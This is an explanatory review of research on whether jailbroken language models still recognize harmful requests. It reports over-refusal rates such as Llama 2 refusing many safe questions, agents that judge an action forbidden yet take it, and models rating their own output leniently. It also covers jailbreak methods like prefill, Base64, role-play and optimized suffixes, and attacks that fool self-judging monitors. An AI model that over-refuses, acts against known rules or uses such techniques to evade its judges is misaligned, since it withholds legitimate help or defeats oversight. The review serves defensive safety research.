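# Do jailbroken language models still recognize that a request is harmful?

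## The question and the terms it needs

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for harmful help. A jailbreak is any input, or any change to the model itself, that gets the help anyway. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, illustrated this with a mild request for help vandalizing a road sign. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 both refused the plain request. GPT-4 answered once they added instructions on how to begin the reply, and Claude v1.3 answered when they sent the request in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits.

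Two explanations fit both cases. Either the attack hid the harm, so that the model processed the request much as it would an innocent one, or the model registered the harm and the attack stopped it from refusing. The first explanation seems more plausible for Base64 than for the GPT-4 prompt, which left the request in plain English and changed only the instructions around it. These are impressions, and the one about Base64 is weak, because a model that answers an encoded question on topic must have decoded it somehow.

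The right defense depends on which explanation is correct. If a jailbroken model still has an internal signal that the request is harmful, a monitor could read that signal, and developers should work on the step from recognizing harm to refusing. If the signal is missing, strengthening that step achieves little, because nothing triggers it. Both explanations may be right for different attacks or requests. *HARC* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that certain attacks suppress refusal whether or not a signal of harm is present.

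### Recognizing harm and refusing

The question only makes sense if recognition and refusal can occur separately. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) separates "harmfulness recognition", the assessment of an instruction as harmful, from "refusal execution", the decision to withhold an answer. *SafeDepth* (2026) uses "readout" and "action" for much the same distinction. Each can be present or absent, which gives four combinations.

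| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **It recognizes harm** | Ordinary refusal of a harmful request | Jailbreak that stopped the refusal |
| **It recognizes no harm** | Over-refusal of a harmless request | Jailbreak that hid the harm; also ordinary help with a harmless request |

The two cases in the lower right cell look nothing alike to an outside observer, but they should look alike inside the model if an attack really hides the harm.

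Over-refusal, in which a model refuses a safe request, is the opposite failure to a jailbreak. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues attribute these refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. Leading models have since improved a good deal. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reported in August 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of a different set of benign requests, and in July 2026 Anthropic described the rate for Claude Opus 5 as among the lowest of any recent model.

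Over-refusal shows that a refusal does not prove the model recognized harm. For example, Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request that Wei and colleagues wrapped in a role-play attack, but it also refused a harmless control request in the same wrapping. However, an over-refusal does not always belong in the lower row of the table. A model may refuse a harmless question because it misreads the question as harmful, in which case it did recognize harm, but mistakenly.

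### What happens inside a chat model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers then use human preferences and feedback from other AI models to train it to follow instructions and, in what is called refusal training, to refuse certain categories of request.

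Chat models tend to refuse in stock phrases, and many researchers, including Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, count refusals by searching for those phrases. The method is easy but a little crude, since a reply without those phrases may still be useless to an attacker. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) checks for this and finds coherent harmful content in 94% of the replies that did not refuse. Attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with under a given attack, depends on how researchers count refusals and whether they check the other replies. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training, used for GPT-5, that rewards the model for being as helpful as it can while keeping its output safe. As a result, some replies now fall between refusing and answering, giving part of what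 the user wanted but leaving out anything actionable.

In a chat, special tokens mark where the user's message ends and where the model's reply begins. This wrapping is called the chat template. Users rarely see it, but the model processes it like any other text. Most researchers have looked for refusal at the template tokens just before the reply.

The tokens pass through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a hidden state, a vector of numbers, and the layer updates it by addition:

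$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

Here $h_t^l$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$. The attention term brings in information only from that token and the ones before it, and the MLP term (a small feed-forward network) transforms each token's state separately. The hidden state at the last token of the request can therefore reflect the whole request, while the state at the last template token can also reflect the template. Zhao and colleagues compare these two positions, and much of the later evidence depends on the difference between them.

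A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's hidden states. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, $w \cdot h + b$, and labels a request harmful if the result is above a cutoff. Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. AUC does not depend on the cutoff, so if a new prompt format shifts all the scores upward, a probe can keep a perfect AUC and still label harmless requests as harmful.

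*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) applies a classifier of this kind to diffusion language models, which fill in a masked answer over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Harmful requests that the models went on to answer had a median harm score of 0.998, while harmless requests that they refused had a median of 0.008. So the typical over-refusal does fall in the table's lower row. But a tenth of the refused harmless requests scored about 0.92 or higher, which means either that the models sometimes mistook a harmless request for a harmful one or that the classifier was partly detecting the upcoming refusal.

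Probe results are easy to overinterpret. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to compile what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a rich catalogue of the information present in models, but the survey warns that drawing conclusions from the presence of information takes care. *What do your logits know?* (2026) gives the standard caution that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies harm, such as alarming vocabulary. A probe's failure is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, because *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that it may be present in a form that the particular probe could not detect.

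To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers intervene on the hidden states. In steering they compute a direction, usually by subtracting one average hidden state from another, and add it while the model runs:

$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the direction is added, and a negative value subtracts it. The vector $v$ is the harmfulness direction when the averages come from the end of the request. The refusal direction, which is associated with refusing, comes from the tokens just before the answer. If adding a direction changes the model's behavior, that direction has at least some causal influence on the behavior.

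### Three meanings of "recognizes"

The claim that a jailbroken model recognizes harm can mean that it labels a request harmful when asked (self-judgment). It can also mean that its hidden states differ between harmful and harmless requests, whatever it outputs, or that this difference affects what the model does. People easily confuse these meanings, which causes much of the disagreement about jailbreaks.

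The clearest demonstration that a model can recognize an action as forbidden and still choose it comes from research on agents, models that choose actions such as running a tool, rather than on jailbreaks. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models scenarios in which an action was feasible but forbidden by a stated policy. They presented each scenario once as a question about whether to allow or block the action, and once as a choice of what to do next. In some cases the model correctly judged that the action should be blocked and still preferred it. Information about the verdict was still present in the model's hidden states during the choice. A probe trained only on hidden states from the question could also rank those from the choice, with AUCs of 0.875, 0.840 and 0.756 at the best layer for each model. But this information had little influence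 on the choice. Steering along the direction that controlled the verdict moved the choice of action only 1.0% to 3.6% as far as steering along a direction derived from the choice itself.

These models showed recognition in the first two senses but mostly not in the third. "Unsafe" here meant breaking a workplace-style rule, so the numbers do not apply to requests for dangerous help, though the reasoning does. *SafeDepth* reports a similar result for harmful prompts. A probe at layer 16 strongly marks a prompt as harmful, yet a single later change in the model's execution path reverses whether the final answer is safe.

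Asking a model whether a request is harmful gives it a new input, and it computes new hidden states to answer. A "yes" therefore does not show that anything in the model marked the request as harmful while it was writing its original answer. Conversely, a model's hidden states may separate harmful from harmless requests even when the model gives the wrong verdict if asked.

A distinction may influence a model's behavior even when a given probe misses it and the model can't report it, though it must still exist somewhere in the computation. Chen and colleagues found that directions with no control over the model's stated verdict could still substantially change which action it chose, so an influence on behavior need not depend on anything the model would say.

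### The main kinds of attack

Most of the jailbreaks in this literature belong to one of six families:

- Optimized suffixes are strings, usually gibberish to a human reader, that a search algorithm appends to the request because they make compliance more likely; *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines the best-known method, GCG.
- Role-play surrounds the request with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the reply, while the request itself often stays in plain view, as in the prompts that Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, took apart.
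- Persuasion argues for the request, with appeals to authority, evidence, emotion or urgency among the strategies that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) lists.
- Rewriting puts the request in different words, for example by replacing sensitive terms with milder synonyms.
- Encoding and code attacks put the request into a cipher, an unusual format or a piece of program code that the model can still follow.
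- A prefill attack supplies the first words of the model's own answer, so that the model continues from an agreement it never produced.

*Snare* (2026) adds multi-turn attacks, which weaken refusal over several messages. Attacks from different families can also be combined. The strongest fixed attack that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 combined several simple techniques and worked on 94% of 32 harmful prompts, compared with 34% for Base64 alone. A combined attack may well both hide the harm and weaken refusal, which makes it hard to attribute its success to either effect.

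### Two ways for safety training to fail

*Jailbroken* also proposed the two causes that writers on the subject still cite, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Each implies something about harm recognition, though neither is a theory of it.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. An attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. One such attack tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. The model has learned to follow harmless-looking instructions, and in ordinary text a refusal is very unlikely to come after such an opening. The attack worked on 22% of the 32 prompts with GPT-4, and on 6% when the researchers replaced the agreement with a neutral greeting. Another attack gives the model rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal. It worked on 25%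 of the prompts, and on none when the researchers inverted the rules.

This account involves no change in how the model understands the request. The safety objective still favors refusal but is outweighed. If the attack stops the refusal in this way, the model should still recognize harm. It should call the request harmful when asked, and its hidden states at the end of the request should separate harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as they do without the attack. Only whatever is associated with refusing should weaken.

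The prediction depends on how attacks are sorted, though. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates competing objectives with a harmful request disguised as an innocuous educational question, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts "for research" framings in the same category. A good disguise changes what the request appears to be, so it could lower harm recognition directly. The prediction based on the label "competing objectives" would then be wrong. Persuasion and some role-play attacks are inherently ambiguous in this way.

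Mismatched generalization occurs when a model acquires abilities in pretraining that its refusal training doesn't cover, because pretraining includes far more kinds of text. The standard example is a request encoded in Base64, which only works if the model is capable enough to read it. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave on-topic answers to 3% of the Base64 prompts and unclear answers to 91%, apparently because it could not follow the encoding.

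Wei and colleagues write that the model responds to such inputs "without safety considerations", but their proposed cause does not imply that the model fails to recognize the harm. Whether it recognizes the harm depends on where it learned what counts as harmful. If it learned this mainly in refusal training, recognition should fail on the same inputs as refusal does, and the hidden states for an encoded harmful request should resemble those for an encoded harmless one. If it learned this mainly in pretraining, it should recognize harm in roughly the same range of requests that it can understand, and only the habit of refusing should be missing. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) lends some support to pretraining as the source. Across 18 pairs of models from before and after the later stages of training, those stages mainly strengthened the computation that produces refusals and had less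 effect on the recognition of harm. This result does not establish that models recognize harm in a request written in cipher.

Whether a model recognizes harm may also depend on when it is tested. With GPT-4, encoding only the request succeeded on 9% of the prompts and encoding only the reply on 6%, against 34% for both together. The researchers infer that what the model has already written of its reply influences whether it refuses, so readable words in the reply can trigger a refusal that the encoded request did not. If so, a probe at the end of the request might correctly find no sign that the model recognizes harm, even though the model would call its finished answer harmful if shown it.

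*Jailbroken* could not test any of this. The paper calls its confirmation indirect because the internals of GPT-4 and Claude could not be inspected. Its labels also recorded only whether a model had refused, answered on topic or produced something unclear.

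## Asking the model to judge its own jailbroken answer

The simplest test of harm recognition is to show a jailbroken model the answer it gave and ask whether the text is harmful, which requires no access to the model's internals. Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) proposed this as a defense in *LLM Self Defense*, with a second instance of the model screening each answer before the user sees it. They also claim in the subtitle that "LLMs Know They Are Being Tricked".

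They tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection. For GPT-3.5, they put the requests in a fictional, hypothetical or well-meaning frame. They had Llama 2 continue a sentence in which it had already agreed to help, much as in a prefill attack. They collected 50 harmful and 50 benign answers from each model, then gave each answer to a fresh instance with a yes-or-no question about harm. The new prompt did not include the original request or the attack.

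When the question came after the text, each model flagged 98% of its own harmful answers. GPT-3.5 flagged none of its own benign answers, and Llama 2 flagged 9% of its own. When the question came before the text, both models flagged 96% of their harmful answers, but Llama 2 also flagged 42% of its benign ones, including an answer about opening a spreadsheet. Llama 2 flagged GPT-3.5's benign answers even more often, at 80% with the question first and 38% with the question last.

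Phute and colleagues suggest that putting the question before the answer primes Llama 2 to look for harm. This fits how attention works, since each token can only draw on what precedes it. The model can therefore use the question while processing the answer only if the question comes first.

The 98% figure comes from an easy test. Phute and colleagues hand-picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2, because some of its continuations sounded agreeable but contained nothing dangerous. They also could not reproduce optimized suffixes, because the search for a working suffix did not converge. So their result covers blatantly harmful answers that the models gave under fairly simple attacks.

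### What a "yes" is worth

A model that answers "yes" to everything catches every harmful answer, so the detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Suppose that a share $p$ of answers is harmful, that the model flags a share $d$ of those, and that it also flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones. Then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Llama 2's better result was $d = 0.98$ and $f = 0.09$. If 1 answer in 100 were harmful, then out of 10,000 answers the model would flag 98 of the 100 harmful ones and 891 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 98 of its 989 flags, or about 10%, would be correct. In the experiment half of the answers were harmful, so about 92% of the flags would have been correct at the same two rates. With the question first, and 1 harmful answer in 100, only about 2% of the flags would be correct.

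The rarity of harmful answers matters to a developer screening real traffic, but a more useful measure of harm recognition is the ratio $d/f$, which is how many times more often the model says "yes" to harmful text than to harmless text. Llama 2's ratio on its own answers was about 11 with the question last and 2.3 with the question first. When it judged GPT-3.5's answers with the question first, it caught every harmful one, but its ratio was only 1.25, so it barely distinguished harmful from harmless text. GPT-3.5's own results as a judge look much better, but 50 benign answers are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate of around 6%.

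The harmless examples also have to match the harmful ones in everything except harm. Ordinary benign answers differ from jailbroken ones in topic, tone and format, and the model could be judging by any of these instead of by harm.

### When the judge sees the attack

Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) got optimized suffixes to work in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*. They used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 safe ones written by GPT-4. Three open models, Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2, produced the answers. The judges were Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4, so only some pairings had a model judging its own answers. The judge saw the request alone, the answer alone, or both.

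Without a judge, the suffixes succeeded on 95% of requests with Vicuna, 89% with Mistral and 45% with Llama 2. With a judge, attack success fell to nearly zero in all three settings. When the models judged their own answers without seeing the request, no attacks succeeded on Vicuna and 1% succeeded on Llama 2. Brown and colleagues conclude that the suffixes bypass a model's refusals without impairing its ability to classify a request as harmful.

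Their own control weakens this conclusion when the judge sees only the request. They attached a suffix trained against Vicuna to harmless requests. Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 flagged all of them, and GPT-4 flagged 68%. Without the suffix, no judge flagged more than 2%. Vicuna also flagged 91% of harmless requests that carried the untrained string that the suffix search starts from. Three of the four judges would therefore have said "yes" whether or not the request was harmful, so their perfect detection on these inputs is not evidence that they recognized harm.

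This behavior is reasonable for a defense. Brown and colleagues note that it is unclear what a model should do with such an input, since the same suffix produces harmful output when someone attaches it to another request. Judging the answer alone gives better evidence, because the judge never sees the suffix.

Brown and colleagues then attacked the judging step. When they optimized one suffix against both the model and the judge, and the judge saw only the request, attack success rose to 57% for Vicuna and 27% for Llama 2. Llama 2 as judge now got every attacked request wrong. When GPT-4 judged the request and answer together, attack success rose from zero to 10%.

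A judge that sees only the answer is harder to attack, because the attacker doesn't write the answer. Brown and colleagues got around this by making the model copy a string meant to fool the judge into its reply. Attack success rose to 67% for Vicuna and 21% for Llama 2. When the judge also saw the request, the rates were lower, at 21% and 6%. All four rates are still below those for the models without a judge.

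A model's verdict on its own answer is also an output, so an attack can change it without changing what the model recognizes. If the model is asked whether its answer is harmful and an adversarial suffix changes its reply from "yes" to "no", the model may have stopped recognizing the harm, or the suffix may only have made the word "no" more likely. The original jailbreak is ambiguous in the same way, since the model may have complied because it didn't recognize the harm or despite recognizing it.

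### Newer models

In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) compared newer models' judgments of a request with their responses to it. They used 500 jailbreak prompts, each a reworded harmful request embedded in an innocent-looking task. Each model answered every prompt and separately judged whether the prompt was harmful. A GPT model judged whether the answers were harmful. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

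| Model | Prompts flagged as harmful | Flagged, but answered harmfully | Missed, and answered harmfully | Share of harmful answers where the model had flagged the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 26.4% | 20.8% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 57.2% | 7.8% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 78.6% | 13.8% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 79.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 62.6% | 0.2% | over 99% |

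Most of this attack's successful jailbreaks therefore used prompts that the model itself labels harmful when asked. The larger model in each family flagged more prompts than the smaller one. *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, added GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to the comparison and found a large gap between judging and answering in almost all seven models.

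The share depends on the attack and the requests, though. *SDGO* also has results for a mix of four attacks, from which one can calculate that Llama 3.1 8B flagged about 62% of the prompts it had answered harmfully and Qwen2.5 7B about 77%. With a second set of requests and two different attacks in the mix, the figures were 82% for Llama and 55% for Qwen, so Qwen did not recognize the harm in nearly half of its successful jailbreaks, even when asked.

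The 500 prompts in the table were all harmful, so these results have the same problem Brown and colleagues ran into. A model that labels anything in unusual wrapping as harmful would score just as well as one that recognizes the harmful request inside. Testing harmless requests in the same wrapping would distinguish the two.

In these experiments, researchers asked the model about the request. In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding and colleagues also reran the check from *LLM Self Defense* on newer models, using seven attacks. They describe the check as assessing the answer, although their printed template has a slot labeled for the user's prompt. The check reduced average attack success from 57% to 7% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 67% to 29% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 74% to 25% for Gemma 2 9B.

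Attacks that hide the request in program code succeeded much more often than the average attack. With the check, they still succeeded 82% of the time against Qwen2.5 and 86% against Gemma 2, down from 100% and 96% without it. These rates come from a search for stock refusal phrases, but GPT-4o also rated the replies for harm from 1 to 5. Qwen2.5's average under the code attack fell only from 4.70 to 4.10, so most of the replies that passed the check were harmful. The check worked far better for Llama 3.1, where the same attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%.

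Models also still flag some harmless answers as harmful. The check replaces any flagged answer with a refusal. After Ding and colleagues added it, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 77% to 61%, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell by 6 percentage points. If flags explain GPT-4o-mini's whole drop, it called about a fifth of its correct answers harmful.

Newer models often recognize harm in what they were tricked into answering, but how often varies a lot with the model and the attack, so the near-perfect detection of 2023 doesn't generally hold for them. The models in these tests all date from before mid-2025.

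The ability to judge also improves with size. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, had 37 chat models judge 534 items in eight categories, using one human annotator's labels as the correct answers. GPT-4o and several open models with at least 32 billion parameters agreed well with the annotator. Of the models with up to 8 billion parameters, only Qwen2.5 7B passed the early rounds of selection. Only 34 of the items concerned jailbreaks, and the judges were mostly rating answers that other models had written. Still, a small model that fails to flag its own jailbroken answer may just be a poor judge.

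### The request or the answer

A model can judge a request and its own answer differently and be right about both. For example, if it responds to a dangerous request with useless instructions, it can correctly judge the request harmful and the answer mostly harmless. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a reply may contain toxic language without fulfilling the request, and that a harmful answer may use neutral language. A dry list of steps may therefore look innocent to a judge that doesn't know what the steps are for.

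Asking the model to judge the request instead of the answer tests more directly whether a jailbroken model recognizes that a request is harmful. But the request usually contains the attack. Leaving the attack in may influence the judge or reveal that the prompt is a jailbreak, while removing it means the judge sees a request that the jailbroken model never received. Judging the answer removes most of the attack, but it shows the judge text that didn't exist when the model decided to comply. If the request was encoded, for example, the harm may appear in plain words only in the answer.

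### The same conversation or a fresh one

In a fresh context, the answer is also no longer presented as the model's own, which can affect how the model rates it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to rate code and actions for risk or correctness. They presented the same material either in a user's message in a new context or as something the model had just produced, with the rating requested in a follow-up question. Models tended to give more favorable ratings in the follow-up. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files.

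The bias depended on whether the material appeared in the model's own turn, and it was strongest when the model had actually generated the material. Telling a model outright that it had written the material made little difference. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

A jailbroken model may well be lenient toward its own answer in the same way, although Khullar and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. If so, when the model is asked in the same conversation whether its answer was harmful, a "no" could come from this leniency, from the attack still in its context, or from a failure to recognize the harm. A "yes" despite the leniency and the attack would be stronger evidence that the model recognizes the harm than a "yes" in a fresh context.

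Training can make such self-reports more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, GPT-5 performs a task and then reports whether it complied, and the training rewards an accurate report regardless of what the model did in the task. OpenAI found that models were more likely to fail to confess when they broke the rules out of confusion than when they misbehaved intentionally.

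This suggests that a model's later report depends partly on what it recognized while acting. The same approach could be useful for studying jailbreaks. An attack that hides the harm should produce fewer confessions than one that only stops the refusal, unless the finished answer reveals the harm.

### From being able to judge to using the judgment

If a model correctly judges its own jailbroken answer in a fresh context, it can recognize harm, but this doesn't show that it used that ability while answering, because asking for a judgment changes the computation.

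In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding and colleagues examined this change inside three models. They compared the final-layer hidden states at the last token for harmless requests, plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. The jailbreaks moved the states toward the harmless side, and adding an instruction to check for harm moved them back. The final layer directly determines the model's next word, so this shift may partly reflect an upcoming refusal rather than recognition of harm.

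They also deleted the words of each prompt one at a time to see which had the most influence on the output. The original harmful request was present in both cases, but its words had more influence when Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 were judging than when they were answering. About 16% of its words were among the 15 most influential when the models were answering, compared with 33% when they were judging.

Asking at the end of the original conversation reflects what the model had available while it answered better than the other ways of asking do. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the question cannot change the hidden states of earlier ones. As long as the software leaves the conversation unchanged, the verdict has to draw on the same states that the model computed while reading the request and writing the answer. In a fresh context, the model computes them all again. But even in the original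 conversation, the question adds new computation, and the model may only then work out that the request is harmful, from states that record little more than its wording. Measuring the hidden states while the model writes avoids this problem.

If a model uses its judgment of harm when it answers, it should answer safely more often on the prompts it flags than on those it misses. The counts behind the table above allow a rough check. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers to 60% of the prompts it flagged and 38% of those it missed. For the 70B model the figures were 38% and 7%, though it missed only 42 prompts. Qwen2.5 7B did not show this pattern, giving safe answers to 6% of flagged prompts and 14% of missed ones. The difference in the Llama models may also arise because blatant requests are both easier to flag and more likely to trigger a refusal.

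Better evidence comes from changing the judgment and seeing whether the answer changes. One way is to ask the model to check a request for harm before it answers, which Ding and colleagues did without telling it to refuse if it found any. Under the rewording attack, the check lowered Qwen2.5's average harm score from 4.86 to 1.98 and Gemma 2's from 4.62 to 2.94. A plain reminder to be responsible lowered them only to 4.38 and 3.72. So in these two models, prompting the judgment seems to influence the answer, which suggests that they either don't make this judgment on their own or make it too weakly to affect what they write. In Llama 3.1, the reminder worked about as well as the check, with scores of 1.24 and 1.30 respectively.

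The other way is to train the model to judge better and see if it also becomes safer. In *SDGO*, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 2,520 harmful prompts with verdicts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attack success across four attacks fell only from 51% to 46%, and for the code attack it rose from 72% to 80%. The share of prompts that the model failed to flag and answered harmfully fell from 23% to 16%, but the share that it flagged and still answered harmfully rose from 28% to 30%. The training apparently improved the model's judgment but had little effect on its behavior.

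Training the model to act on its verdicts was far more effective. Ding and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward based on the model's own verdicts. When the model had flagged a request, it received the largest reward for a safe answer and the largest penalty for a harmful answer. Attack success on the same test fell from 51% to 3%, so the untrained model's verdicts were good enough to teach it to refuse, even though it had not been acting on them. When they added the training in judgment, attack success fell from 3% to 0%. They take this as a sign that judging and answering are now closely linked, but a drop of three points is too small to show it.

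## Warnings and late refusals inside jailbroken answers

Asking a jailbroken model whether a request is harmful adds new computation, but some jailbroken answers already contain an unprompted warning or refusal. The model may open with a disclaimer, for example that the activity is illegal, and then comply in full. It may also start to comply and then refuse, or give the whole harmful answer and end with a warning.

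A disclaimer at the start of a jailbroken answer has to be based on the request, because the model hasn't written any of the answer yet. A warning at the end may be based on the answer instead, so it is weaker evidence that the model recognized the request as harmful.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined a case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku partly complied with a disguised request for bomb-making instructions. According to a follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the model complies if it recognizes only that the request is about a bomb, and starts to refuse once it recognizes that the request is about making one. Pressure to write a coherent sentence also kept it complying mid-sentence. If this account is right, the attack hid the harm at first, and a late refusal in such a case reflects late recognition of the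 harm.

### How often models turn back

Evaluators usually give each answer a single label, so their results rarely separate these patterns. For example, *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports one attack success rate for each safety benchmark, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

A search for stock refusal phrases can count an answer as a refusal because of one sentence, even if full instructions come before or after it. It can also miss a closing warning that uses none of the phrases. A judge that rates the answer's content should count full instructions as harmful even if they come with a disclaimer, though an answer that breaks off early may contain too little to be useful.

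Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Course-Correction*, come closest to counting late refusals and closing warnings. They took 500 harmful requests with harmful answers and gave ten open models the first 10 to 80 tokens of each answer, as if the model had written them. They sampled 20 continuations of up to 32 tokens, and GPT-4o judged whether each one turned away from the harmful answer.

Llama 3 8B corrected itself 96% of the time, Phi-3 Small 89%, Qwen2 7B 85%, Llama 2 7B 62%, ChatGLM4 9B 39% and Zephyr 7B 21%. The rates for the other four models, including the largest, Qwen2 72B, were between 10% and 18%. These lowest rates may consist mostly of judging errors, because in a check on 100 samples, GPT-4o wrongly identified a correction in about 15% of the continuations that had none.

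Some models were less likely to correct themselves after a longer harmful opening, but for Llama 2 and Vicuna 7B, the correction rate fell at first and then rose again. When Xu and colleagues let these two models write up to 256 tokens, they found more corrections, many of them late. They also gave GPT-4o a stricter rubric that counted a correction as timely only if it came before the model completed the harmful answer. The share of corrections that met this standard fell as the harmful opening got longer.

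All of these figures come from prefilled answers. They don't show how often the same models add warnings under role-play, persuasion or encoding attacks.

### Why late refusals should be rare

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models, which had only been through pretraining. A jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. For each position $k$ in those answers, they measured how differently the two versions predicted the next token:

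$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer before token $k$, and $\pi$ stands for a model's next-token probabilities. This KL divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. It was far higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

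The first few words of a reply are enough to make a model look safe. Llama 2's chat version began its replies to the harmful instructions with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. When Qi and colleagues made Llama 2's base model start with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Neither base model had received safety training, but a refusal phrase is usually followed by the rest of a refusal.

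To see why training would settle for this, split the probability of a harmful answer $h$ into its first token and the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability that a model gives a full harmful answer is the probability that it starts one multiplied by the probability that it continues after starting. If the first probability is tiny, the product is tiny too, even if the second is close to 1. Standard training does little to reduce the second. Human writers don't normally produce examples in which someone starts giving harmful help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives hardly any penalty for what would follow.

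A prefill attack supplies that first factor. Llama 2's chat version gave harmful answers to 0% of the instructions without an attack, 42.1% with 5 harmful tokens prefilled, and 57.0% with 40. It still avoided a harmful answer in 43% of cases with 40 tokens, so "seldom turns back" is a little too strong for Llama 2.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect with longer openings in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They used answers averaging over 3,500 tokens, written by a GPT model they had fine-tuned to be harmful. They prefilled text from these answers and looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens. Prefilling 25 tokens reduced refusal from nearly 100% to below 10% in recent models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

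These results differ widely from the 96% for Llama 3 in *Course-Correction*, but the studies used different models and prefilled answers. They also counted differently. Xu and colleagues counted any correction, while a phrase search misses a model that changes course without a stock refusal. How often models are found to correct themselves therefore depends a good deal on how researchers elicit and count corrections.

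Zhang and colleagues also brought refusals back by inserting the template tokens that normally open the model's turn into the middle of the harmful answer. Most well-aligned models then refused more than 95% of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4 after 500 prefilled tokens. This fits the account of Qi and colleagues, since the models refused at the kind of position where training had taught them to refuse. It also means that a model's failure to stop on its own is poor evidence that it hasn't recognized the harm.

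### Training models to turn back

Qi and colleagues tried to extend the effect of safety training further into an answer with what they call safety recovery examples, in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal partway through. They fine-tuned Llama 2's chat version on 256 harmful requests, starting the refusal after up to 100 harmful tokens in half of the training examples, and mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. The rate of harmful answers after a 40-token prefill fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. On AdvBench, the success rate of optimized suffixes fell from 65.6% to 19.0%.

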